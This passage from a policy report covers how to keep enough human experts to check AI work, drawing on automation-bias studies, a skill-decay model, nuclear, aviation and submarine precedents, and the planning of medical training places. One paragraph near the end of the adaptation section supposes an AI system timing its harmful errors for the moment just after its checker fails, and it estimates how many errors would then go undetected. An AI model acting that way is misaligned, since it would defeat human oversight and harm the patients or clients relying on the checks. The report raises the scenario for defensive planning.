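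This is encouraging because the judges lacked the knowledge that the debaters had. But each question had a definite answer in the text, and the debaters could support their arguments with quotations that a program had verified. Judges may have no such evidence in a dispute over whether a tumour is growing or whether a contract will survive a lawsuit. If debate also works in such disputes, a general practitioner might be able to check some of the work that now needs a specialist.

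AI judges have done worse on questions of judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models and found no improvement. Two scored near chance, and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

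With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best model may have been doing little better than guessing. For the same reason, a score slightly below chance is not evidence that a model has got worse. The task is hard even for experts, who are estimated to disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs.

METR found similar weaknesses, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But METR rated the newest models' work on such designs as borderline acceptable, up from clearly below standard a year earlier, so we cannot safely assume that people will still be better in 2036.

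Progress on such tasks may be slower because developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Identifying successes is easy when a program can check the answer and much harder when nobody knows for years whether the answer was good. Developers can instead reward answers that experts judge to be good, but then the model learns to match the experts, including their mistakes.

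### When people cannot do the checking asked of them

Many laws depend on effective human checks. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others require that officials can overrule the system or take a meaningful part in the decision. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make a faulty system look safe, and officials may take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

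If Green is right about every kind of oversight, training more experts would waste money. But people may check poorly because they don't know enough, or because the job gives them too little time and information to use what they know.

The evidence suggests that more training would not be enough. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong AI advice scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for those who received only correct advice.

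Changing the task looks more promising. Doctors in the study by Goh and colleagues had an ordinary chatbot and gained almost nothing. Doctors in the study by Everett and colleagues had to give their own assessment, saw where it differed from the AI's, and gained 7 to 10 points. The two studies used different cases and systems, so the task design may not explain the whole difference. Whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor also made no clear difference.

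Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, and the programme detected 29 percent more cancers. Human checking can therefore be useful even when people do much less of it.

Even with a well-designed task, human checkers need knowledge. Showing a doctor where the AI disagrees helps only if the doctor can work out which answer is right. For experienced practitioners, task design seems the more likely problem, but a beginner who has always relied on AI may also lack the knowledge.

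A hospital could separate the two causes by randomly assigning doctors to four groups: one would get extra training, one a redesigned task, one both, and one neither. Each group would review the same cases, including some in which the AI was wrong. The hospital would count the AI errors each group corrected and the correct AI answers it overruled. Green similarly proposes that governments should have to show that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

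### Where checking will still need experts

We can better predict whether a task will still need expert checkers if we know whether a non-expert can tell if the answer is right and how soon a mistake becomes visible.

| Can a non-expert check the answer? | When does an error show? | Examples | Likely need for experts in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Soon | Whether a cited court case exists; whether a program passes its tests | Low, mainly to decide what to test |
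| Yes | Late | Whether a roof lasts 30 years; whether a sales forecast comes true | Moderate, because waiting for the result is too costly |
| No | Soon | Anaesthetic doses during surgery | High at first, but may fall quickly as AI learns from results |
| No | Late | Structural design, cancer screening, long-term contracts, AI safety research | High, and likely to last longest |

A wrong anaesthetic dose may affect a patient's blood pressure within minutes. An expert has to be there to respond, but the hospital also gets a clear record that people and AI systems can learn from. If a structural engineer underestimates the load on a beam, nothing may happen until a heavy snowfall twenty years later. By then the same mistake could be in hundreds of buildings.

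People are also least reliable where errors take longest to appear. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop trustworthy intuition only in predictable environments with good feedback. An engineer who has never seen one of their designs fail may be very good or just lucky. Society could therefore need human checkers most in the fields where it has the least evidence that they can do the job.

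Most professions contain several of these kinds of task. A radiologist may find out about a missed large pneumothorax the same day, but not about a missed small tumour for years. Checking a legal brief also involves several kinds of task. Planners who ask how many radiologists or lawyers the country will need in 2036 are therefore combining tasks that AI will probably take over at very different times.

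## How large a reserve of experts is enough, and how is it kept in practice?

A hospital that checks scans with an AI tool needs more skilled readers when the tool fails than on an ordinary day. A reserve is the expertise an organisation holds beyond what routine work requires, so that people can keep finding errors when their automated checker fails. Its size depends on how many errors people must catch without the checker and how long they must work without it before help arrives. Nuclear plants, airlines, weapons laboratories and shipyards have all had to deal with rarely used skills, some more successfully than others.

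### Measuring what people can do without the checker

Gan and Gan plan a reserve in three steps. An organisation first names the error it has to catch. It then works out what evidence people would still have if the checker failed. Finally, it asks whether their skill would last until new training or some other response took effect. For a small pneumothorax, radiologists would still have the image, the patient's history and earlier scans. The hospital would have to test how many cases they find with those alone.

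Counting staff can't replace this test, partly because checking often involves several jobs. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large AI research conference, rose by 60 percent, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 32 percent, so the number of papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

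Counting the errors people catch is not enough either, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan therefore use the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", which measures how well a person can tell faulty work from sound work:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 percent, 1.64 for 95 percent and −1.64 for 5 percent. Someone who guesses flags sound and faulty work at the same rate, so their d′ is zero.

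Suppose one reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound work, while a colleague catches 80 percent of errors but wrongly flags 20 percent of sound work. Their d′ scores, which measure how well they tell errors from sound work, are 1.64 and 1.68. The colleague is hardly more skilled and catches more errors mainly by flagging work more readily.

The index also shows how much of the result comes from people and how much from the checker. If their evidence is independent, the squares add up:

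d′² with the checker = what untrained people can see + trained skill + the checker's contribution

An organisation can therefore test the same people with and without the checker. The skill that training and practice have to maintain is the square of their unaided score minus the square of the score untrained people get.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Additional skill is worth less to an organisation when its checker is already good. In Gan and Gan's model, adding one unit of skill to the weakest of three checkers raises the share of errors caught from 47 to 59 percent, while adding it to the strongest raises the share from 99.1 to 99.4 percent. Practising without automation slows work equally in both cases, so an organisation with the strongest checker has less reason to have its people practise.

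The table shows what happens when each organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including all harm from missed errors. The checker then fails after a long period of working well.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
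| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation, not from measurements of real workplaces. Gan and Gan chose its inputs, including a 15 percent loss of skill per period and a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time, so the direction of the result is more informative than the exact percentages.

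The organisation with the strongest checker foresees that its staff will lose skill and accepts this, because over the long run it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. But it misses 41.3 percent during interruptions, compared with 23 percent. When its checker first fails, its staff do little better than untrained people, who would catch about 13 percent of errors.

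Whether this is acceptable depends on the kind of harm missed errors cause. If the harm simply adds up, the average matters. If an error missed during an outage could cause a disaster, a regulator may prefer a minimum standard that applies every day. In the model, requiring each organisation to catch at least half of all errors whenever its checker fails adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the strongest. Even then, upkeep and harm together cost the organisation with the strongest checker less than half as much as the one with the weakest. A hospital could therefore buy the better tool and spend part of the saving on practice.

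Organisations that don't bear all the harm they cause keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker first fails.

The result depends on the checker being a substitute for skill. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and improving such a tool could lead an organisation to keep more skill. Gan and Gan show that, in their model, the checker substitutes for skill whenever people wrongly flag more than about 2.3 percent of sound work. This also holds under stricter limits if untrained people using the checker catch at least half of the errors. The colonoscopy study in Poland fits the prediction that unaided work gets weaker, but it cannot show that this mechanism was the cause.

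### How many experts to hold

Suppose a country needs 100 experts who can find a certain kind of error unaided. Each year 4 percent of them leave, training takes ten years, and nobody is in training when the checker fails. Students who start at once will qualify ten years later, so the existing experts must still number 100 after nine years of departures:

starting stock × 0.96⁹ = 100

Since 0.96⁹ is about 0.693, the country needs 144 experts at the start. The general rule is:

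starting stock = experts required ÷ (yearly survival rate)^(training lag − 1)

The survival rate is the share of this year's capability that remains next year. It falls when people leave and when those who stay lose their skill. The table shows how many experts a reserve must start with to keep 100 capable ones with nobody in training.

| Training lag | 4 percent lost each year | 8 percent lost each year |
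|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 113 | 128 |
| 10 years | 144 | 212 |
| 15 years | 177 | 321 |

The country needs fewer experts at the start if people are already in training. If four finish training each year, they replace the four who leave, and 100 experts are enough from the start. If only two finish each year, the country needs 122.

Producing four new experts a year from a ten-year course means having about 40 people in training at any time, so the country is choosing between roughly 44 extra experts and 40 trainees. Trainees usually cost less to employ, though someone has to teach them. They also keep the profession going after the tenth year, by which time the extra experts have gone. But the country has to have started training them before the checker failed, because training that starts afterwards produces no experts for ten years.

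Few software failures last ten years. If the checker will be back in a week, almost nobody leaves in the meantime, so a hospital needs 100 people who can do the work that day. The full calculation matters when an organisation loses a checker for good, perhaps because the checker turns out to have missed the same errors as the AI it was checking. Regular practice is the main protection against short failures, while long ones also require enough people and a steady supply of trainees.

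The share of time a checker works is a poor guide to how many experts to keep in reserve. A checker that fails for an hour every day and one that fails for 15 straight days each year both work about 96 percent of the time. Most scans can wait an hour, but the 15-day failure requires a larger reserve because many scans cannot wait that long.

A checker can also fail without anyone noticing, because it may keep running normally while new equipment or different patients make it less accurate. Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker itself on recent cases, since a reserve of experts can't help until someone knows it is needed.

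### Ways to manage with a smaller reserve

During a failure, people can flag work on weaker suspicion. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepts false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, it catches 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent, with no additional skill. But 200 of every 1,000 sound reports would need a second look, instead of 50. The extra checks come at a bad time, so this is easier where a second look is quick.

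An organisation can also delay decisions or suspend the service. A law firm can often ask for more time to file a brief, and a software company can stop releasing updates until its checker is working again. A hospital can postpone a routine mammogram but not a scan of someone struggling to breathe. The reserve then has to cover only the cases that can't wait, which may be a small share of the total.

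Keeping a second checker may be cheaper than keeping people in practice, if it fails at different times from the first and makes different mistakes. Two AI products from separate companies may still fail together if both depend on the same cloud service. Checkers can also share mistakes, as in Gan and Gan's example of a human reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. If a second checker is good enough and independent, the human reserve can be very small or zero.

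### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

American reactor operators must work shifts totalling 56 or 60 hours a quarter to keep an active licence, under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. That is a little more than a tenth of full-time work. Under the text published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a shift counts only if the operator holds a crew position that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague is not enough.

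An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Since ordinary shifts rarely involve an emergency, operators also rehearse specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and take an annual operating test. A newer, less exact rule for operators with a "general licence" requires the plant's own training programme to set "an appropriate periodicity" for the full requalification exam, according to the eCFR.

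The rule for airline pilots is easier to meet. A pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The rule sets no minimum for manual flying between takeoff and landing, when automation usually controls the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, estimated that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time, according to the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

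In 2013, after pilots made more errors while flying manually, the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the agency was poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually. The FAA also lacked a sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual skills or their ability to monitor the automation, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills Pilot Monitoring* (2016). The auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). That is a small sample for judging what airlines do, but its size matters less for the finding about the FAA's own records.

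Recent practice seems to help. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that practice caused the difference. In another study they cite, pilots who relied on automation kept their physical control skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. Checking AI work is almost entirely mental, so experts who do it may lose skill faster than pilots lose their physical skills.

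### Nuclear weapon designers without test explosions

American nuclear weapon designers lost their most direct feedback in 1992, when the United States stopped test explosions. By about 2000, only around 50 people in the country knew how to design a weapon and had test experience, according to a press article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Half of the laboratory's designers with test experience were in their mid-fifties. For several years after 1992, the weapons programme made little effort to recruit successors or record what the older designers knew. Someone who was 30 when testing stopped turned 64 in 2026, so most of that generation has probably retired.

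The government gave designers other real problems to work on. They use simulations to explain the results of past tests and compare the simulations with new laboratory experiments. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes "subcritical" experiments as an important source of data and confidence. These experiments use nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the weapons programme, says an underground explosion in Nevada in September 2026 used only chemical explosives.

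Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, concludes that this approach has worked. Miller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had told Congress in 1992 that stricter limits on testing would be unwise until the country had found ways to prevent the loss of expertise. Every year since testing ended, the heads of three laboratories and the military commander responsible for nuclear forces have separately assessed whether a test is necessary. Before the laboratory heads decide, the evidence is examined by an internal group assigned to look for flaws and by a team from another laboratory, which does its own calculations.

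But designers have kept only the skills they used. In Miller's view, they still do the yearly assessments of ageing weapons well, while their skill at making major modifications "has atrophied". Miller also considers overconfidence the greatest risk at the laboratories, since designers may not recognise the limits of what they know.

The claim of success is hard for outsiders to check. Most of the evidence is secret, Miller spent a career in the programme, and no test explosion has shown whether the designers' judgements since 1992 are right.

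The effort is also expensive. Miller puts the programme's yearly budget for research, testing and engineering at $3.28 billion. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $20.38 billion in regular funding for all weapons activities in 2026 and requests $27.44 billion for 2027. Much of this wider budget pays for factories and refurbishing weapons, so it greatly overstates the cost of preserving expertise. About 60,000 people work at the laboratories, plants and other sites.

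The programme now includes seven warhead modernisation projects at once, which should give designers more practice at making changes. The laboratories have hired thousands of people in recent years, and their directors are now concentrating on keeping them, according to the American Institute of Physics.

### British submarines after a gap in design

Britain let its submarine design skills decline and then had to rebuild them. When work on the Astute class began in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, according to RAND, a research organisation that studied the programme for the Ministry of Defence. The yard had kept some designers busy with surface ships, but that work was too simple to preserve the skills needed for a nuclear submarine.

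The ministry had also reduced its own expertise. About 50 of its staff had overseen the previous class at the shipyard, but only four remained for Astute. Officials expected the contractor to take over responsibility. They also assumed skilled government staff would move to private companies, but many had already retired or changed careers. With so few people at the yard, the ministry had little idea how the work was going. In August 2002 the programme turned out to be more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

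In 2003 the ministry arranged for help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of Electric Boat's designers and managers worked on the project, roughly a dozen of them at Barrow. The ministry also rebuilt its own team there to more than 30 people. By 2009 the expected cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late.

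Lost skill was only one of the causes. The contract price was unrealistically low, the yard's ownership kept changing, and the company struggled with unfamiliar design software. RAND does not estimate how much each contributed. It also does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap, since keeping thousands of people employed would have been expensive too. Its criticism is that neither the ministry nor the company allowed for the cost of rebuilding. Scott, in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*, describes the loss of knowledge and skills as a continuing problem over the 25 years before 2026.

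The US Navy faced a similar gap in submarine design work and asked for an estimate before it began. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* that keeping designers and engineers through the gap would cost less than letting them go and rebuilding later. The cheapest plan kept about 800 of them at Electric Boat and about 1,050 at the country's other submarine yard, counting those who had ordinary work to do. The Navy would also need to spend $30 million to $35 million a year to keep enough of its own designers.

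The staff would need suitable work, however. They could improve an existing submarine or design new ones that nobody would build, but Schank and colleagues doubted that this would fully preserve the staff's skills. They preferred to start the next design five years early and spread the work over 20 years instead of 15. This would require no extra staff, though parts of the design might be out of date by the time the first submarine was ready.

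### Adapting these methods to AI

The reactor rules are the easiest to adapt. Gan and Gan suggest requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the checker, and supervised practice for anyone who falls below the minimum. These measures need not take much time where AI saves only a modest amount. At Northwestern Medicine, AI drafts saved an average of 29 seconds per X-ray report. If radiologists there wrote one report in ten without a draft, the average time per report would rise by about three seconds. The same share of unaided work would add far more time in a job where AI cuts a week's work to an hour.

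Nobody knows whether writing one report in ten without AI would be enough to keep radiologists in practice. A hospital could start with a figure like that and adjust it according to how well its radiologists do in unaided tests. It would also have to record how much unaided work they actually do, which the FAA failed to do for manual flying.

Testing how well experts catch errors takes many errors, and real ones may be too rare. An examiner can plant them, for example by putting a sign error or an unsuitable statistical method into an analysis that others have already verified. But a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′, a person's ability to tell the two apart, only to within about half a point either way. That is enough to reveal a serious weakness in one person, but not a gradual decline from one test to the next. Pooling results from a whole department would help. Planted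 errors also test only for the kinds of mistake that the examiner thought of.

A hospital or engineering firm could use two ideas from the weapons programme at much lower cost. An archive of old cases with known outcomes could serve the same purpose as the records of past tests, and a second team could reach its own answer before seeing the first team's. The programme's designers have also become less able to make major changes. Engineers who only review AI-drafted plans may similarly remain good reviewers but forget how to draft a plan. If the AI became unavailable for years, their firm would need people who could do both.

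Much of the weapons programme would be harder to copy because it has a single customer, the federal government, which pays billions of dollars a year to maintain expertise that it hopes never to use in war. A law firm that kept a reserve would have to persuade its clients to pay higher fees, while a rival without one could charge less. A rule requiring every firm to keep a reserve would remove that disadvantage.

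The Astute submarine programme shows that governments need their own reserve of experts. A health regulator that leaves all the checking to hospitals and AI companies may lose the ability to tell when something has gone wrong, as Britain's Ministry of Defence did. Britain could borrow designers from the United States, which had kept building submarines. But if hospitals everywhere adopt similar AI tools at about the same time, their experts may all lose the same skills, leaving no country with experts to spare.

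None of these professions faced a machine that might choose when to introduce an error. Gan and Gan's basic model also leaves this out, but they point out that an AI system trying to cause harm would do best to wait until just after the checker fails. At that point, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 78.5 percent of errors, compared with a long-run average of 8.8 percent. A minimum standard that holds every day therefore protects better than a good average, but it can be very demanding. The organisation with the middle checker would need 6.3 times as much skill as it keeps to catch 99 percent of harmful attempts during a failure while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound work. Suspending the service until the checker works again would often be more realistic.

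## How should training places be set when nobody knows the date?

A government deciding whether to fund a training place in 2027 could make either of two mistakes. It could train someone whose work AI has taken over by the time they qualify, or fail to train someone whom hospitals or firms turn out to need. Officials can choose sensibly without knowing when AI will take over the work, but they have to judge how likely that is to happen before the trainee qualifies and how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

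### Comparing the two errors

Suppose that one missing expert costs society 2 units over a career, after allowing for the money saved on training, and that one surplus expert costs 0.5. If *p* is the chance that AI makes the expert unnecessary, training one more person pays when:

(1 − p) × 2 > p × 0.5

The left side is the expected cost of not training the person, and the right side is the expected cost of training them. The two are equal when *p* is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80 percent. In general:

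threshold = cost of a missing expert ÷ (cost of a missing expert + cost of a surplus expert)

If there is a 60 percent chance that AI makes the expert unnecessary, training a person costs 0.3 on average and not training them costs 0.8. The government should therefore train the person, even though it will probably waste the money. If both mistakes cost the same, the government should train only when the chance that AI makes the expert unnecessary is below 50 percent.

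The same rule can set the total number of experts to aim for. Suppose planners think a country will need between 600 and 1,200 experts in 2037, with every number equally likely. If having one expert too few costs as much as having one too many, they should aim for 900, the middle of the range. If a missing expert costs 2 and a surplus one costs 0.5, they should aim for 1,080. At that point, the last expert has an 80 percent chance of being unnecessary, and the expected costs of the two mistakes are equal. Shops make the same calculation, known as the newsvendor problem, when they order goods they cannot return.

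AI may also take over an expert's work mid-career. In the example, an expert whom society needs for a full career is worth 2.5 units: the 2 lost without them plus the 0.5 spent on training. If that value is spread evenly over 30 years, six years of useful work repay the training cost. A student who qualifies in 2037 would need to be useful only until 2043 to repay it, ignoring the cost of changing careers then.

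The experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave AI about a 20 percent chance of outperforming top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2039. That probability is far below the threshold, although AI could take over a single profession much sooner.

### Deciding in stages

The government can fund training in stages instead of committing to all ten years at once. Suppose it spends 0.2 of the 0.5 before it learns whether AI will take over the work, and can save the other 0.3 if it will. Starting someone's training then risks only 0.2, so the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 0.2), or about 91 percent. A planner who sees an 85 percent chance that AI will make the expert unnecessary should refuse to commit to a full course at the outset but still fund the first stage.

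This assumes that the government knows the answer when the first stage ends. If the evidence by then is right only four times in five, the threshold is about 86 percent, and staging still helps, but less.

The calculation favours a first stage shared by many specialties, so that people who leave one can enter another without repeating their early training. British doctors already train this way. Most spend five or six years at medical school and two in general hospital posts before starting a specialty. American students choose a specialty near the end of medical school. In both countries, a student hoping to become a radiologist can still become a family doctor if AI takes over image reading before they specialise.

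If choosing later adds a year to training, it takes away about a thirtieth of a useful career, or 0.08 units in the example. Being able to stop early saves 0.3 units, but only if AI makes the expert unnecessary. So the extra year is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above about 22 percent, or somewhat higher once the cost of the extra teaching is included.

Short conversion courses allow an even later decision. The reserve in the earlier example needed 144 experts at the start to keep 100 for ten years with nobody in training. If practising doctors from a neighbouring field could convert in two years, 104 would be enough. A course could cover just part of a specialty. Emergency physicians already look at chest X-rays, so a hospital might teach some of them to find small pneumothoraxes in images that an AI system has reported as normal. The hospital would have to test them without the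 AI before relying on them, and the emergency department would have to be able to spare them.

### Uncertain costs and other uses for the money

Nobody has measured the cost of a missing or surplus expert well enough to rely on the 80 percent figure. The table shows how the threshold changes as the cost of a missing expert varies and the cost of a surplus one stays at 0.5.

| Cost of a missing expert | Threshold if all 0.5 is lost | Threshold if only 0.2 is lost |
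|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 56% |

Training too many experts may do harm beyond the wasted training. Roberfroid and colleagues warn that surplus physicians may provide care that patients do not need, and that those with too little work may provide worse care. Having too little work matters for oversight because experts need practice to stay able to find errors.

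The harm can also grow faster than the size of the mistake. A country that is ten radiologists short can usually still get its urgent scans read, but one that is 3,000 short may not. Ten surplus radiologists can probably find other medical work, whereas 3,000 would compete for the same jobs. AI is likely to affect a whole specialty at once, so planners should estimate the harm from large mistakes directly instead of multiplying the harm from one missing or surplus radiologist.

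A more serious objection is that the money could improve automated checks instead. A better checker could be in use within a year or two, and a hospital can copy it at little cost. Suppose the 0.5 units spent on training one person would prevent 1 unit of harm if spent on checkers. Training then has to prevent more harm than that to be the better use of the money, and the threshold falls from 80 to 60 percent.

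In some fields, automated checkers are a good reason to train fewer people. Software that looks up every citation in a legal brief is a better investment than another lawyer who does the same. But developers need experts to build a checker for cancer screening and to find out what it misses. Gan and Gan's model shows that a better checker also leads organisations to keep less skill in reserve, so spending money only on checkers would leave people less able to cope when one fails. Planners should weigh spending on checkers against spending on training separately for each kind of error.

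### Protecting surplus graduates

The rule adds up costs regardless of who pays them. If AI takes over a specialty in 2035, the government will have wasted some money, but the graduates will have lost years of earnings and may have large debts. Students also know less than officials about how many others the government is training.

A ministry that ignores the graduates' losses will train too many people. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 comes from public funds and the graduate bears the other 0.2. If the ministry counted only its own money, it would use a threshold of 2/(2 + 0.3), or 87 percent, instead of 80 percent. If it had to compensate surplus graduates, it would bear the whole cost and have a reason to use 80 percent.

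Several schemes discussed in England could form part of such protection. *Plan B* (Rolewicz, 2025) proposed that the government consider writing off clinical graduates' student loans in return for years of work in the National Health Service (NHS). Another option is free or subsidised training for students who promise to work there, which Wales already offers through a bursary. These schemes are mainly meant to keep staff from leaving. They would do little for surplus graduates, because those the NHS does not hire cannot earn the write-off.

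The government could fix this by also writing off the loan of any graduate who receives no suitable offer within, say, two years. If each graduate owes £80,000 and has a 25 percent chance of receiving no such offer, the promise costs an average of £20,000 per graduate.

England also has a job guarantee scheme for new nurses and midwives. Rolewicz points out that the scheme may require employers already short of money to fund more posts. A permanent guarantee could also keep people in work that AI does better. A guaranteed post for a year or two, with a conversion course, would protect graduates without preserving those jobs.

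### The case for cutting places now

There is a good argument for cutting training places now. AI has repeatedly reached expert level on bounded tasks within a year or two, while training a specialist takes ten years or more. Each new class commits public money and a decade of its members' lives. A short pause would also do little harm, because most of the experts a country will have in ten years are already working or in training. In the profession of 1,000 people described earlier, halving the intake for one year would leave it only 20 people short and give the government another year to gather evidence about AI.

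That trade would be reasonable if the pause lasted only a year. But a year's evidence is unlikely to settle the question, so the same argument will probably apply the next year and the year after. Eleven halved classes in a row cut that profession to about 819. Governments have also been slow to reverse such decisions. Congress left its 1997 limit on Medicare-funded residency places almost unchanged until December 2020.

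A government that keeps training places open can still stop or redirect students at the end of each stage. If it closes places and later needs more experts, it must wait for new students to complete the whole training. A teaching department that has no trainees for several years may also lose its teachers.

Someone who is 95 percent sure that AI will make an expert unnecessary should cut places even with staging and costs of 2 and 0.5. But this is a much stronger claim than being 95 percent sure that AI will be able to do the work, because it also requires that regulators let AI work unchecked and that hospitals need no reserve of experts for when it fails. Few people could defend such confidence for a profession that checks structural designs or cancer screening, where errors may stay hidden for years.

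The case for cutting training places is stronger in fields where a non-expert can check the answer and mistakes show quickly. It is also stronger where qualified people already cannot find work, since another trainee adds nothing until somebody pays for another post. These are reasons to cut places in particular fields, after looking at the tasks and job market in each.

### How the Netherlands revises its intake

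The Netherlands regularly revises its estimate of how many doctors to train. About every three years, a body called the Capaciteitsorgaan, founded in 1999, estimates how many should start training in each specialty. Its board represents the medical professions, the institutions that train doctors, and the health insurers. The health minister decides how many places to fund and need not follow its advice.

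Sharing the decision in this way has the advantage of giving people outside the specialty a say. Roberfroid and colleagues found that members of a specialty had produced most of the published forecasts for that specialty. In one American example, forecasters expected the number of paediatricians to grow much faster than the number of children. They concluded that paediatricians might need to offer more services, treat young adults, or compete for children who were seeing other doctors. Insurers, who pay for the care, have more reason to suggest training fewer paediatricians.

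Dutch planners start with the current number of doctors and how many they expect to leave, then calculate how many trainees to admit so that supply matches demand in about ten to twenty years. They also ask experts how new technology and moving tasks to other staff will change the work. Planners can therefore include an estimate of AI's effect and correct it three years later.

The country applies these decisions after medical school. Training then takes three years for a general practitioner (GP) and usually four to six for a hospital specialist. A change in specialist intake therefore affects the number of qualified doctors sooner than a change in medical school places would.

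Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden judged in 2012 that a decade of this planning had plausibly kept the supply of Dutch GPs in balance with demand. In 2013 they checked the model against the actual number of GPs between 1998 and 2011. The average error of its forecasts ranged from 1.9 to 14.9 percent, and the model usually predicted too few GPs. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate.

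Roberfroid and colleagues show that a 1992 forecast of the number of French physicians was 0.4 percent too high after two years, 2 percent too low after seven, and more than 7 percent too low after twelve. These comparisons test only forecasts of supply, not of demand.

The Dutch system has not prevented every imbalance. Some newly qualified hospital specialists had trouble finding permanent posts in the mid-2010s. Training places in the care of older people have often gone unfilled, and some rural areas are short of GPs. Setting a national target for each specialty cannot ensure that doctors want the work or will move to where patients live.

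Regularly revising intake mainly limits how long a mistake can last. If planners wrongly halve the intake of the 1,000-person profession and correct it after three classes, the profession ends up about 58 people short, less than a third of the shortfall that eleven halved classes would cause.

Frequent revision can also cause new swings. With a ten-year training lag, an official who looks only at current vacancies will keep adding places long after enough people have enrolled, which is the mistake students make in the cobweb model. Planners can avoid this by counting everyone already in training. They could also limit each change to, say, 10 percent unless several kinds of evidence support a larger one.

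### England's workforce plan

England has tried to replace a large expansion with a plan that relies more on technology, and has repeatedly missed its deadlines. The original 2023 NHS plan covered 15 years. The Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026) explains that the 2023 plan predicted a shortfall of 260,000 to 360,000 staff by 2036/37 if the government did nothing. The plan aimed to double medical school places and nearly double nurse training places by 2031/32.

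This would have been difficult even without AI. The Health Foundation, an independent charity, calculated that one in six first-year undergraduates would have had to choose a clinical course. The government promised an additional £2.4 billion for training, but that did not cover employing people once they qualified.

In July 2025 a new government rejected the targets. Its ten-year plan for the NHS, *Fit for the Future* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025), called for fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected. According to the Health Foundation, the government expected to manage with fewer by changing the mix of skills in each team and using technology to save staff time. The government promised to give details in a new workforce plan.

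The Financial Times reported on a draft of that plan in May 2026, and pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal* summarises the report. Under the draft, staff numbers would grow by 1.1 to 2 percent a year, compared with 2.6 to 2.9 percent in the 2023 plan. The draft called the 2023 targets "a path to financial ruin". It also said AI could "completely substitute" for some roles and help with consultations by pointing out risks and important facts about the patient.

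Over ten years, the draft's growth rates would add 12 to 22 percent to the workforce, while the 2023 plan's rates would add 29 to 33 percent. At the middle of each range, the NHS would have about 11 percent fewer staff than under the 2023 plan. To treat the same number of patients, each staff member would have to do about 12 percent more than that plan assumed. Better prevention could close some of the gap by reducing demand.

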